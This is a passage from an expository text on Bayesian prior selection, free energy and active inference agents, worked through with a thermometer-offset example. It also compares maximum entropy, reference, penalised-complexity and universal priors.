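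This happens because Bayesian inference scores a whole distribution of curves. When complex curves all pass near the origin but disagree elsewhere, averaging them gives narrow predictions at the origin and wide ones away from it. This average can describe the data better than any single curve with constant noise, even though the individual curves are poor. The evidence correctly scores the averaged prediction, but it is a mistake to use that score to decide which curve, or which set of terms, is right.

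Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1, which changes the score to

complexity − η × accuracy

For the hot baths, the best prior variance of the offsets is zero when η is 5/9 or less, which removes the spurious offsets. At η = 0.75 they remain, but the complex model's lead shrinks from 5.1 to 1.5.

When the model is right, the repair wastes data. With normal noise of known variance, halving the weight has the same effect on the posterior as halving the number of readings. The ten readings from the technician's first thermometer, which averaged 0.8 degrees, favoured an offset by 1.7 nats at full weight, but favour it by only 0.4 nats at η = ½.

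### Whether the weight can be adjustable

Sometimes the right weight follows from a fact about the data. Suppose a fault in the technician's software records each of her ten readings four times. If she treats the 40 records as independent and they average 0.5 degrees, the evidence favours an offset by 3.0 nats, whereas the ten real readings slightly favour no offset. Even with a perfect thermometer, this mistake would lead her to find an offset in 33% of tests instead of 10%. A weight of ¼ corrects the error exactly. This weight reflects how many independent readings she has, so she can defend it like any other modelling assumption.

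The weight on complexity can also represent an assumption about noise. In *Symmetry and Complexity in Object-Centric Deep Active Inference Models*, Ferraro, Van de Maele and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict how household objects look from new viewpoints. They minimised squared error plus β times complexity, for values of β from 0.25 to 100. This is equivalent to minimising ordinary free energy with normal noise of variance β/2, so a large β amounts to assuming that differences between the images are mostly noise. As β increased, the networks represented similar views of an object by the same internal state, first where the object was symmetric and then even for the front and back of a cracker box. At very high β, every view had the same state.

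In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, no such fact fixes the weight, so they choose it by prediction. For each candidate weight η, they go through the data in order, predict each point from the earlier ones, and add up the errors. Minimising the weighted free energy could not select the weight. When the data are discrete, accuracy is never positive, so a weight of zero always gives the lowest free energy, and the data then have no effect.

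Approximation errors call for the opposite correction. Harvey and colleagues multiply the log likelihood by D/N, which was more than 1,000 in their example with 1,000 photographs. This is equivalent to counting each photograph more than 1,000 times. This weighting produced the fit with 87.3% accuracy, and on larger data sets it cut a search over priors from more than 88 hours to under 3 with comparable accuracy. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) similarly found in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that wide two-layer networks balance fit and complexity only if the complexity term is rescaled by a factor that depends on the ratio of observations to neurons.

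Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that a single weight cannot completely undo the damage. The table gives the weight on complexity, 1/η, calculated from their formulas for the technician's offset, written as a sum of M products, in the limit of large M.

| Method | Weight on complexity | Estimated offset | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | 1 |
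| Mean-field, weight chosen to match the mean | 0.45/√M | 0.45 | 1 |
| Mean-field, weight chosen to match the variance | 1.30/M | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Mean-field, Harvey and colleagues' weight | 5/M | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The mean starts to respond when the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but the variance responds only once the weight shrinks in proportion to 1/M. By then the prior no longer affects the estimate, which is the average of the readings. Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that no weight of the form τ/M^c recovers both the mean and the variance. The proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer. Their simulations, with up to 268 million hidden units, agree with the predicted limits.

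Any weight other than 1 also changes the meaning of the score. The exponential of negative free energy no longer approximates the probability of the data, so a difference of 3 nats no longer means odds of 20 to 1. If the analyst chose the weight for its predictive success, the justification for the resulting prior is also predictive success, which is a reasonable standard but a different one from the evidence.

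When the analyst can identify the fault, it is better to improve the model or the approximation. If the technician suspects that hot water makes her readings noisier, she can keep the ordinary weight and add a model with two noise levels and no offsets. With only one reading per bath, she cannot tell an offset from noise, so this model has the same log evidence as the model with ten offsets. A second reading in each bath would favour the correct explanation by about 3 nats per bath on average.

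## Agents that revise their own priors

So far, the technician has compared priors using readings she already had, but some comparisons need new data. She cannot tell a sensor error from a display error using those readings, but she could by connecting the sensor to another display. Friston and his collaborators have built simulated agents that similarly choose what data to collect and revise their models as they go.

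### Choosing data that separate models

These agents use *active inference*, in which a single generative model serves for perception, learning and action. Variational free energy scores a model on data it has already received. To choose an action, an agent needs a score for data that the action might produce, called the *expected free energy*:

G(action) = expected cost − expected information gain

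Designers express the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome's negative log probability under that distribution measures how undesirable it is. Information gain is the divergence of the agent's beliefs after an outcome from its beliefs before, averaged over the outcomes the agent predicts. These beliefs can be about the current state of the world or the model's parameters. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* adds beliefs about which model is right.

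Suppose two models are equally probable. If they predict opposite outcomes of an action with certainty, the action has an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If they make the same prediction, the action gives no information about which model is right, however uncertain the outcome. This calculation takes little compute with Bayesian model reduction, because the agent only has to add the counts it expects to its current ones and score the models again.

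### A puzzle with three balls

The main experiment uses a puzzle that Friston and other colleagues introduced in 2017. Each trial has three balls, on the left, in the centre and on the right, and each is red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It can also name a colour, and then learns whether that was correct. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball.

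The agent starts with a complete model of the puzzle except for this rule, for which it has 81 equally probable candidates. It counts how often each combination of ball colours, gaze and answer leads to correct or incorrect feedback, starting from the average of the counts that define the 81 rules. It then uses model reduction to compute the probability of each rule from its counts. Once the log odds of the most probable rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, the agent replaces its counts with the ones that define that rule.

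Before this commitment, the agent has no preference between correct and incorrect feedback, so it names a colour on almost every move to see what happens. Afterwards it prefers correct feedback to incorrect by 8 nats and plans two moves ahead. In the game the researchers describe in detail, it committed on trial 18 and gave no wrong answers after that.

Over 64 games, the agent most often found the rule after about 14 trials. It needed nine in a couple of games and more than 40 in some others. The researchers then repeated the games with the same sequences of balls, but left some kinds of information gain out of the agent's choice of action.

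| What the agent sought information about | Average trials to discovery | Average score (correct minus incorrect answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball colours, parameters and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Ball colours only | 28.5 | 89 |
| Nothing | No rule found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

Seeking information about parameters and rules shortened discovery in all but five games. This is good evidence that the two together help, but the comparison removes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The researchers tested them separately in only one game, where the agent that didn't seek information about rules still had two plausible candidates after 32 trials.

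In principle, the puzzle can be solved in fewer trials. Each trial reveals at most which of three colours is correct, so a perfect reasoner who knew the feedback was reliable would need at least about four trials to distinguish 81 (3⁴) possibilities. The agent is slower partly because it does not eliminate a rule after one failed prediction. The researchers suggest replacing zero counts with a small value such as 1/32. A failed prediction in a new situation then sets a rule back by ln 33, or 3.5 nats, so a rival has to fail about five times before the true rule leads it by 16 nats.

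In one game the agent committed to the wrong rule after only six trials. The researchers describe this as jumping to a conclusion, which they expect to be rare with a high threshold. But a rule that leads by 16 nats should be wrong only about once in 9 million games, so the chance of at least one error in 64 games would be about 1 in 140,000. The agent's log odds are probably too extreme. This may be because, when the agent has not looked at a ball, it divides that trial's count among the colours the ball might have. Model reduction then treats these fractions as observations of several different situations.

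Such an error can also be hard to undo. To stop the agent exploring further, the researchers suggest multiplying the chosen rule's counts by a large number such as 512. The agent would then need roughly 512 contradictory observations of the same situation before its prediction there fell to even odds. The researchers also mention keeping the counts small, which would let the agent recover much sooner.

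The researchers compare the moment of commitment to a sudden insight, or "aha moment". It is sudden partly because the agent averages the rules' counts only once, at the start, and then updates each situation separately. If it instead averaged the rules' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities, feedback on one arrangement of balls would immediately change its predictions for others. Its predictions therefore stay poor until it commits, even though the probability of the true rule has been rising for many trials.

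### Where the 81 rules came from

Any of the 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and answer could in principle lead to correct feedback. Adding assumptions about symmetry leaves 81 rules.

| Assumption | Possible rules | Bits needed to specify one |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination is either correct or incorrect | 2⁴³² | 432 |
| Each arrangement of balls has one correct combination of gaze and answer | 16²⁷ | 108 |
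| Each arrangement picks out one ball, whose colour is the answer | 3²⁷ | 43 |
| The colour of one particular ball decides which ball to match | 81 | 6 |

The paper mistakenly gives 16²⁷ as 2³¹ instead of 2¹⁰⁸. The assumptions do not form a strict sequence, because the final rules ignore where the agent is looking, but this does not affect the total reduction. The designers supplied about 426 of the 432 bits, and the agent's data supplied about 6.

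An agent without these assumptions would need far more data. Even if it could see all three balls at once, it would have to learn 108 combinations of colours and answers separately. If they came up at random, it would need about 1,000 trials to be 99% sure of meeting every one. The researchers calculate 500, but that gives a 99% chance of meeting any particular combination, not all 108.

Such strong assumptions are not necessarily a weakness, because the researchers derive them mechanically from the model's structure, for example from the three colours that balls and answers share. A similar procedure could therefore generate rules for other puzzles. The researchers could also have required each cue colour to point to a different ball, which would have left 18 rules, including the true one. They chose not to because this would have excluded simple rules such as "always match the left ball".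 That choice depended on their judgement, before the agent had seen any data, of which rules were plausible.

In the experiments, the true rule is also always among the candidates. The threshold of 16 nats compares the rules only with each other, so if all of them were wrong, the agent could still commit to the least bad one. The 81 candidates also include duplicates. "Always match the left ball" appears three times, once for each ball that could serve as the cue. If this rule were true and the agent kept the copies separate, none could have a probability above 1/3, so the agent would never commit. Removing such copies leaves 75 distinct rules, although the researchers count 79.

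### A prior that favours informative mappings

Behind the symmetry assumptions is a more general proposal for choosing priors. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised structure learning*, treat the choice of a model as an action and derive its prior probability from expected free energy. A mapping A from hidden causes to outcomes has a prior probability proportional to exp(−G(A)), where

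G(A) = expected cost − I(causes; outcomes)

Here I is the *mutual information*, the average number of nats of information that an outcome provides about its cause. If the agent has no preference among outcomes, this prior favours mappings with high mutual information. Reference priors also maximise information, but about a model's parameters.

This does not obviously fit with keeping complexity low, because the new prior rewards mutual information, and free energy penalises complexity. Mutual information is a form of complexity, since it is the average divergence of beliefs about the cause after an outcome from beliefs before it.

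For example, a hidden switch might be up or down with equal probability, and a lamp on half the time. In one model the switch determines whether the lamp is on, and in the other the lamp is independent of the switch. Both models give every observation of the lamp a probability of ½, so no number of observations of the lamp alone could separate them. In the first model, seeing the lamp reveals the switch's position, so complexity is 0.69 nats and accuracy is 0. In the second, complexity is 0 and accuracy is −0.69 nats. The two models therefore have equal free energy. The mutual information between switch and lamp is 0.69 nats in the first model and 0 in the second, so the new prior favours the first by 2 to 1.

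The new prior is thus added to free energy minimisation rather than derived from it. The addition is sensible for an agent that has to act, since the agent cannot use hidden causes for planning if it cannot infer them. The prior is a weaker guide to which model is true, because a model with a separate cause for every observation can have very high mutual information, and only the evidence then counts against it.

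Mutual information also does little to identify a particular rule. In the three-ball puzzle, a third of the possible colour answers are correct, which gives a mutual information of 0.64 nats if all combinations are equally likely. A mapping that marked a random half of them as correct would give a higher value, 0.69 nats. The researchers acknowledge that mutual information reveals little about which rules are plausible, and they give the 81 rules equal prior probability.

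The cost term is harder to defend, because it makes a model more probable if it predicts outcomes the agent prefers. With the preferences in the three-ball puzzle, a mapping that made every answer correct would start out about 3,000 times as probable as one that made every answer incorrect. The puzzle avoids this bias because the agent has no preferences while it learns the rule. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) suggests that linking learning to goals is an advantage, because agents that learn only what is useful for acting may end up with simpler models. That would be a reason to use such models, but it would not make them more likely to be true.

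### Growing a model one observation at a time

The three-ball agent chooses from a fixed list, whereas the model in *Supervised structure learning* starts with one hidden state and can add more. After each observation, the published algorithm compares an explanation that uses the most likely existing state with one that uses a new state. It keeps the new state only if this lowers free energy without reducing mutual information. This rule is stricter than the paper's equations, which add mutual information to the log evidence as a log prior, so a large gain in one could make up for a loss in the other.

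Friston and colleagues first applied this to handwritten digits. Each training image was labelled with its digit, but the model had to discover the styles in which people write it. The researchers assumed that each digit has 128 equally common styles, so the prior odds that the next image shows a new style fall as the model discovers more. With one style known, the odds are 127 to 1 in favour of a new one, and with 64 known they are even. After 2,048 examples of each digit, most digits had about 50 common styles, while "1" had about 16. The remaining styles appeared once or twice.

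The model classified 96.12% of 10,000 test images correctly, compared with more than 99% for the best methods. Model reduction then removed 65,448 of its 2,336,768 parameters, or 2.8%. This raised the log evidence by 5.53 nats per pixel, a very large gain of about 2,800 nats over the 512 pixels the model used. Accuracy rose only to 96.14%, a net gain of two images, probably because the evidence measures how well the model predicts pixels rather than how well it identifies digits.

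A second experiment added movement, with three shapes that could move up, down, left or right on a grid of nine by nine pixels. From a sequence of images, the model learned separate factors for vertical position, horizontal position and shape, along with the possible movements. Those images showed only the first shape moving. The model then chose its own movements to cover what the images had not shown, and visited every position within 128 moves. After about 300 moves, it was taking each shape to a rewarded location and leaving it there.

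This success depended on the order of the images. The researchers showed the first shape in every vertical position, then moving vertically, then in every horizontal position, and so on. Each new factor had to appear while all the earlier ones were in their first state, and the method could add states or movements only to the newest factor. The researchers acknowledge that this turns structure learning into a problem of teaching. The order of the images gave the model much of the structure, as the symmetry assumptions did in the three-ball puzzle.

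The third test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which three coloured balls sit on three towers and only the top ball of a tower can move. The model learned the 60 possible arrangements as states of a single factor, with six kinds of move, and found no simpler set of factors to describe them. After exploring to learn the effects of its moves, it solved all 100 test problems when it planned five moves ahead. It solved fewer when it planned less far ahead, which shows that planning helped. The test included no comparison that would show how much the learned structure itself helped.

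### What merging adds in simple video games

*AXIOM* (2025) provides such a comparison. AXIOM is an agent that learns simple video games from screen pixels. Its four mixture models group pixels into objects, sort the objects into types, describe motion as a set of simple patterns such as falling or bouncing, and record which situations lead to which motions and rewards. Each model adds a component when none of its existing ones explains a new observation well enough.

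Every 500 frames, a reduction step tries to merge components of the model of situations. It generates imaginary situations from the model and merges two components if this does not worsen the free energy of its predictions about rewards and motions. Suppose the agent loses a point whenever a ball reaches the bottom of the screen, and records each loss as a separate component. Merging these components can produce one that covers the whole bottom edge, including places where the agent has not yet missed the ball.

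The researchers compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning systems. BBF learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3 learns a neural network model of its surroundings. Each system played ten games for 10,000 steps, and the table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
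| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM scored higher than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied with the better of them in two. The researchers write that it did at least as well as both in every game, but its average scores in Cross and Drive were lower than either baseline's. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

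AXIOM averaged a score of 71 over the ten games with merging and 37 without. Gold and Hunt account for almost 90% of this difference. In both, the player moves freely around the screen, so a lesson learned in one place is useful in many others. The average was higher without merging in Cross, Impact, Jump and Aviate, although some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

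Even without merging, AXIOM beat both baselines in seven games. Much of its advantage therefore comes from its built-in assumptions that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and affect each other only when close. Its designers also created the games, whose single-coloured shapes fit these assumptions well. When they fixed the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting AXIOM learn it, the average score improved in nine of the ten games. Da Costa and colleagues rightly cite AXIOM as evidence that structure learning is practical, but the agent did not discover its most important priors, and *AXIOM* acknowledges this as its main limitation.

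Revising a model can also affect which data an agent collects next, as in the game Cross, where the player has to cross a road without being hit by cars. With merging, all safe upward moves soon belong to one familiar component. The agent has little left to learn from these moves, so it seeks information by colliding with different cars. Without merging, each position on the road has its own component, and the agent explores the far side because it has rarely been there. The researchers conclude that merging too early can harm learning, and leave the best timing for future work.

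Seeking information also had mixed results. AXIOM's average reward was higher without it in eight of the ten games, because many of the most informative events, such as collisions, lose points. But average reward can be misleading. The best average in Cross, −7, came from an agent that had stopped trying to cross after a few collisions.

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* describes a similar result from 2026. An agent controlling a mechanical system could learn but had no drive to seek information. At first, it sometimes matched or outperformed an agent that could learn and had that drive. The researchers attribute this to a simple environment and lucky random exploration.

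Another experiment tested whether an agent could start with too many hypotheses and remove the extra ones. The system had three operating regimes, but the agent's model allowed for five. After 600 time steps, model reduction removed the redundant hypotheses and kept what the agent had learned about the others. Over 100 runs, its inferences and performance were comparable to those of an agent given the correct number from the start. Reduction can evidently remove a small surplus without harm. A system with more regimes than the model allows for would be a harder test, because pruning alone cannot add the missing hypotheses.

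### Sleep and human judgement

Friston and his collaborators have suggested that the brain does something like model reduction during sleep or quiet reflection, when no new data are arriving. The idea is plausible because model reduction does not need new data. It also has a precedent in the wake–sleep algorithm (Hinton and colleagues, 1995), which trains a neural network on data the network has generated. But that algorithm adjusts connections and does not choose which ones to delete.

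Giulio Tononi, Chiara Cirelli and their colleagues found that synapses in mice are smaller on average after sleep than after a period awake. This fits the suggestion, but it also fits a general weakening of connections that saves energy or makes room for new learning. A direct test would check whether sleep preferentially removes the connections that a model of the animal's experience does not need. The three-ball simulations cannot test this, because the agent reduces its model whenever the evidence passes a threshold, with no sleep involved.

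More direct evidence that people penalise complexity comes from preregistered experiments in which Eugenio Piasini and colleagues showed people scattered dots and asked which of two shapes had produced them. In theory, more flexible shapes incur a complexity penalty that depends on features such as their dimension and size. People tended to prefer the simpler shape, broadly as this theory predicts. They kept doing so even when it made their answers worse, while certain artificial neural networks adapted. This suggests that people have a bias towards simplicity that resembles the complexity penalty but persists when the task no longer calls for it.

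## Other rules for choosing priors

Minimising free energy fits the prior to the readings being analysed. Four other rules set the prior without using those readings, starting instead from stated constraints, the design of the experiment, a simple base model or the length of a computer program. For the second thermometer, whose ten readings average 0.5 degrees, the rules give quite different estimates.

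### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the information. If a quantity has possible values i with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is highest when all the values are equally probable. If the information consists of the averages of some functions f₁, f₂ and so on, the solution is

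pᵢ ∝ exp[λ₁f₁(i) + λ₂f₂(i) + …]

where the λs take whatever values reproduce the averages. In Jaynes's example, an impurity atom can sit at many sites in a crystal, and earlier experiments showed that a certain cosine of its position averages 0.3, where no preference between sites would give 0. The rule makes each site's probability proportional to exp(0.63 × cosine). This is a mild preference. It changes the predicted chance that the atom reflects a neutron from 0.50 to 0.48.

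The usual rationale for the maximum entropy distribution is that it assumes the least beyond the given information. *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) also gives an older argument from Boltzmann. When a large number of items are sorted into classes, the logarithm of the number of ways to obtain given proportions, divided by the number of items, is roughly the entropy of those proportions. The maximum entropy distribution is therefore the one that can arise in the most ways.

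If the technician knows that offsets have mean 0 and variance 1, the rule gives her a normal prior with those values. She then estimates the offset at 0.45 degrees, and the log evidence is 0.06 nats below that for "exactly 0". If she instead knows that the average absolute offset is 0.8 degrees, the rule gives a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Her estimate falls to 0.40 degrees and the log evidence rises by 0.03 nats, so the choice between these two constraints makes little difference here.

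Maximum entropy does not supply its own constraints, however. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* questions whether anyone ever knows exactly a mean and a variance and nothing else. The technician expected thermometers to be right "to within a degree or so", which is vaguer than a variance of 1. *Minimax entropy* (2025) adds that the rule does not determine which features of the data to constrain, so choosing a model requires a second rule.

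A more serious problem is that, for continuous quantities, the result of maximum entropy depends on the choice of variable, as it does with the principle of indifference. Suppose the technician knows only that the standard deviation of offsets is between 0.1 and 10 degrees. The probability that it is below 1 degree is then 9% if she applies maximum entropy to the standard deviation, 1% if she uses the variance and 99% if she uses the precision.

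Jaynes recognised this problem and proposed a further principle, which is to find the changes of variable that leave the problem essentially the same and require the prior to respect them. For a scale such as a standard deviation, this gives a density proportional to 1/σ and a probability of 50%. One can then measure entropy relative to such a reference density, m:

−∫ p(θ) ln[p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ = −KL(p ‖ m)

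This quantity does not depend on the choice of variable, but without constraints the best p is m. *Maximum Probability Theorem* (2019) cites Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman's objection that this is circular, because choosing m is much like choosing the prior.

The same divergence is the complexity term in free energy, which is why Da Costa and colleagues describe minimising complexity as a constrained form of maximum entropy. But there the prior takes the place of m and the result is a posterior, so the similarity does not give a way to choose a prior.

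### Reference priors

José Bernardo proposed in 1979 to choose the prior that lets the data teach the analyst as much as possible. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, start from the expected information

I = ∫ p(y) KL(p(θ | y) ‖ p(θ)) dy

This is the expected information gain that active inference agents use to choose actions, here calculated for a whole experiment. Berger and colleagues imagine repeating the experiment k times and look for the prior that maximises I as k grows without limit. In that limit the data would determine the parameter completely, so I measures all the information the analyst is missing. The resulting prior does not depend on the number of independent readings. A change of variables leaves I the same, so the rule gives an equivalent prior in the new variables.

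For the thermometer's offset, the *reference prior* is flat over all possible values. It gives an estimate of 0.50 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.32, the same as the readings alone would give. But a flat prior over an infinite range does not integrate to 1, so its height is arbitrary, and so is the model evidence calculated from it. The technician can therefore use this prior to estimate the offset but not to test whether there is one.

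One rule maximises the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, or expected information. Free energy instead penalises the divergence for the data actually observed, or complexity. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) stresses that expected information is a property of the whole experiment, not of one realised posterior. For a normal prior with variance v and n readings, it is ½ ln(1 + nv), or 1.20 nats for the technician's ten readings and prior variance of 1. The complexity after those readings was only 0.85 nats, because their average of 0.5 was closer to the prior mean than she would expect under the prior. With v = 100, the expected information is 3.45 nats and the complexity is 2.96.

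Even on average, though, the two rules favour different priors. If the noise is the same for every offset, a prior that leaves more to learn also makes vaguer predictions. Its free energy, averaged over the data that the model itself predicts, is the entropy of the noise plus I, so Bernardo's rule chooses the prior with the highest average free energy. The rules differ because they have different purposes. The reference prior is for an analyst who wants the data to dominate the estimate, while minimising free energy favours a prior that predicted the observed data well.

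Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014) point out in *Penalising model component complexity* that reference priors are hard to derive for large models and change whenever the analyst adds or removes a component. These priors also depend on the order in which the analyst ranks the parameters by importance. The probabilities of m outcomes can be ordered in m! ways, and the choice of order can strongly affect the posterior.

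### When the data are finite

Because no experiment is repeated infinitely often, *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) maximises the same expected information for the number of readings the experiment will actually produce. The resulting prior almost always puts all its weight on a set of separate points.

Let f(θ) be the divergence of the data distribution at θ from the model's average prediction. The best prior puts probability only where f reaches its maximum, because moving probability there from anywhere else would increase the expected information. With finite data, f is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it cannot stay at its maximum over an interval unless it is constant everywhere. The best prior therefore puts probability only at isolated points. The exception is a problem with an exact symmetry,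 such as an offset with no limits.

If someone will toss a coin only once, the best prior gives probability ½ to "always heads" and ½ to "always tails". If the technician knows that an offset is at most 1.5 degrees either way and will take one reading, the best prior gives probability ½ to −1.5 and ½ to 1.5, which rules out a perfect thermometer. For a range ten standard errors wide, or about 3.2 degrees with ten readings, Mattingly and colleagues found that the best prior puts all its probability on five points. If the readings average 0.5, the posterior divides most of its probability between the two nearest points, zero and about 0.8.

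The shared prior fitted to many thermometers by minimising free energy also consists of points, but the data determine where those lie. Here the technician can calculate the points before taking a reading. Mattingly and colleagues acknowledge that these points are very likely to miss the true value, but they do not consider this a flaw, because a useful theory leaves out details that the experiment cannot detect. This is reasonable for prediction, but it makes the prior unsuitable as a statement of what the technician believes about offsets.

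When there are several parameters, the best prior favours simpler models if the data are too poor to support complex ones, without any explicit penalty for complexity. In one example, a radioactive source contains equal amounts of two substances, and an experimenter measures the radiation at two times to learn their decay rates. When the measurements are very noisy, the prior puts all its weight on extreme cases in which each substance decays either instantly or never. With less noise, it adds points where the two rates are equal, which is a model with one parameter. It adds points that require two separate rates only when the data are precise.

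The rule can also rank models by how much information the measurements are expected to give about their parameters. At one noise level, the model with equal decay rates scores 1.42 nats and the full model with a standard prior scores 1.30, while the best prior scores 1.63. A model with a single fixed value scores zero because there is nothing left to learn about that value. Maximising expected information thus prevents the collapse onto the best-fitting value that occurs when any prior can be chosen to minimise free energy. However, the scores do not depend on the actual measurements, so they cannot show that the two rates are equal.

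Abbott and Machta (2022) show in *Far from Asymptopia* how assuming unlimited data can go wrong. They fitted a sum of 26 exponential decays to 26 measurements with the *Jeffreys prior*, which equals the reference prior in ordinary problems with one parameter. Most of the 26 parameters had almost no visible effect, but together they pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the best fit. Adding such parameters barely affected the prior for finite data. This is strong evidence against the Jeffreys prior in large models but weaker evidence against reference priors, because Bernardo's method takes parameters one at a time, partly to avoid such problems.

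The prior for finite data is hard to compute, and it changes with the experiment. If the technician decides to take ten more readings, she needs a new prior, and the change in her posterior no longer follows Bayes' rule. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) addresses the difficulty of computing reference priors by training networks to approximate them.

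### Penalised complexity priors

Simpson and colleagues build a prior around a *base model*, the simplest version of some part of a model. For the thermometer, the natural base model has no offset, and the standard deviation σ of the offset's prior shows how far a model departs from it. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the base model, g.
2. Measure the distance of a more flexible model, f, from it as d = √(2 KL(f ‖ g)).
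3. Give d an exponential prior, λ exp(−λd), so that each further step of the same length reduces the density by the same factor.
4. Set λ by stating how probable a large departure is.

For a normal offset, d is proportional to σ, so σ has an exponential prior. (The divergence from a model with zero width is infinite, so we take a limit and absorb the constant into λ.) If the technician thinks there is a 1% chance that σ exceeds 1 degree, then exp(−λ) = 0.01 and λ = 4.6. Half the probability is then on values of σ below 0.15 degrees. She would get the same prior if she worked with the variance or the precision, because the rule penalises the distance between models, which doesn't depend on how they are parameterised.

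With this prior, the technician estimates the second thermometer's offset at 0.15 degrees, and the log evidence is 0.13 nats higher than for "exactly 0". If she instead allows a 1% chance that σ exceeds 5 degrees, rather than 1 degree, the estimate roughly doubles, to 0.32 degrees, but the log evidence is still only 0.06 nats lower than for "exactly 0". The scale she states therefore affects the estimate more than the comparison with "exactly 0".

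Simpson and colleagues want to stop a prior from forcing complexity on a model. They say a prior *overfits* if its density is zero at the base model, because the posterior then has almost no support there even when the base model is true. They prove that every continuous prior on the precision overfits if it has a finite mean, including gamma distributions that statistical software long used as defaults.

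Simpson and colleagues do not recommend using these priors directly to test hypotheses, although the resulting tests find the right answer as data accumulate. The basic version also fails when a few of many coefficients are large and the rest are zero. If each coefficient has its own exponential prior, a λ large enough to keep most of them near zero leaves almost no probability for large ones. Simpson and colleagues suggest a prior with heavier tails, or one that first chooses how many coefficients are nonzero.

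Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that notions such as "base model" and "overfitting prior" are conceptual rather than mathematical, so the method may not extend far beyond particular models. The objection is fair where the simplest model is debatable. For a time series, for instance, the base model could assume no dependence between successive values or no change at all. *Wasserstein complexity penalization priors* (2023) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance but still needs a base model.

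### Universal priors

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every hypothesis that a computer can express. One fixes a universal computer, meaning one that can simulate any other, and finds the shortest program that generates each hypothesis's predictions. A simple version of the *universal prior* is

P(h) ∝ 2^(−length of the shortest program for h)

with length in bits. Duersch and Catanach weight their descriptions of priors in the same way. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1 before rescaling. The appeal is that no computable hypothesis has zero probability. Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability distribution generates a sequence of bits, the total expected squared error of a universal predictor's probabilities stays finite, however long the sequence continues.

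No general procedure can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, so nobody can compute this prior exactly. It also depends on the choice of computer. A program for one computer will run on another with a simulator added in front, so changing computers alters the shortest program's length by at most the length of a simulator. This limit is the same for all hypotheses, but it may be large.

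An offset of exactly half a degree fits the technician's readings 1.25 nats, or 1.8 bits, better than an offset of zero. The universal prior therefore favours zero if the program for ½ is at least two bits longer than the one for 0. On most computers it probably is, but someone could design one on which ½ has the shorter program. If the true offset is ½, each reading favours it over zero by 0.18 bits on average, so it would take about 550 readings to overcome a 100-bit disadvantage. The choice of computer eventually stops mattering for predictions, but with ten readings it can determine which offset is favoured.

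### The five rules compared

The technician's estimates in the table use a prior mean fixed at zero for free energy minimisation, a variance of 1 for maximum entropy, and a 1% chance that σ exceeds 1 for the penalised complexity prior.

| Rule | Looks at the readings? | Can rank models? | What the analyst must supply | Survives a change of variables? | Estimated offset (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
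| Minimum free energy | Yes | Yes | A set of candidate priors | Yes, if the candidates are converted too | 0.30 |
| Maximum entropy | No | No | Constraints, and a reference density for continuous quantities | Only with a reference density | 0.45 |
| Reference prior | No | Only in the version for finite data | A design for the experiment, and an order for several parameters | Yes | 0.50 |
| Penalised complexity | No | Not designed for it | A base model and a scale | Yes | 0.15 |
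| Universal prior | No | Yes, in principle | A computer or language | Up to a constant factor | Depends on the computer |

In practice, free energy's invariance to the choice of variables has limits. If the technician searches only normal priors over σ, she will get a different answer than if she searches only normal priors over ln σ. A mean-field approximation can also change with the choice of variables, because parameters that are independent in one description may be correlated in another.

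The four numerical estimates differ by about one standard error of the readings. With 1,000 readings that averaged 0.5, they would all be between 0.49 and 0.50. Log evidence cannot show which rule is best. The prior chosen by free energy has the highest log evidence in the table, 0.29 nats above "exactly 0", but only because the technician chose its variance to maximise it.

### Combining the rules

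An analyst can use one rule to supply an input that another needs. Bayesian model reduction needs a broad starting prior, and maximum entropy can provide one from a stated constraint. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the result still favours no offset by 0.06 nats and still depends on the variance. However, the technician can now justify the variance with the maker's records or whatever else supported the constraint.

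Some priors cannot serve as the starting point for reduction. A flat reference prior has no definite evidence to compare with, and the prior for finite data puts probability only on separate points, so reduction cannot add any between them.

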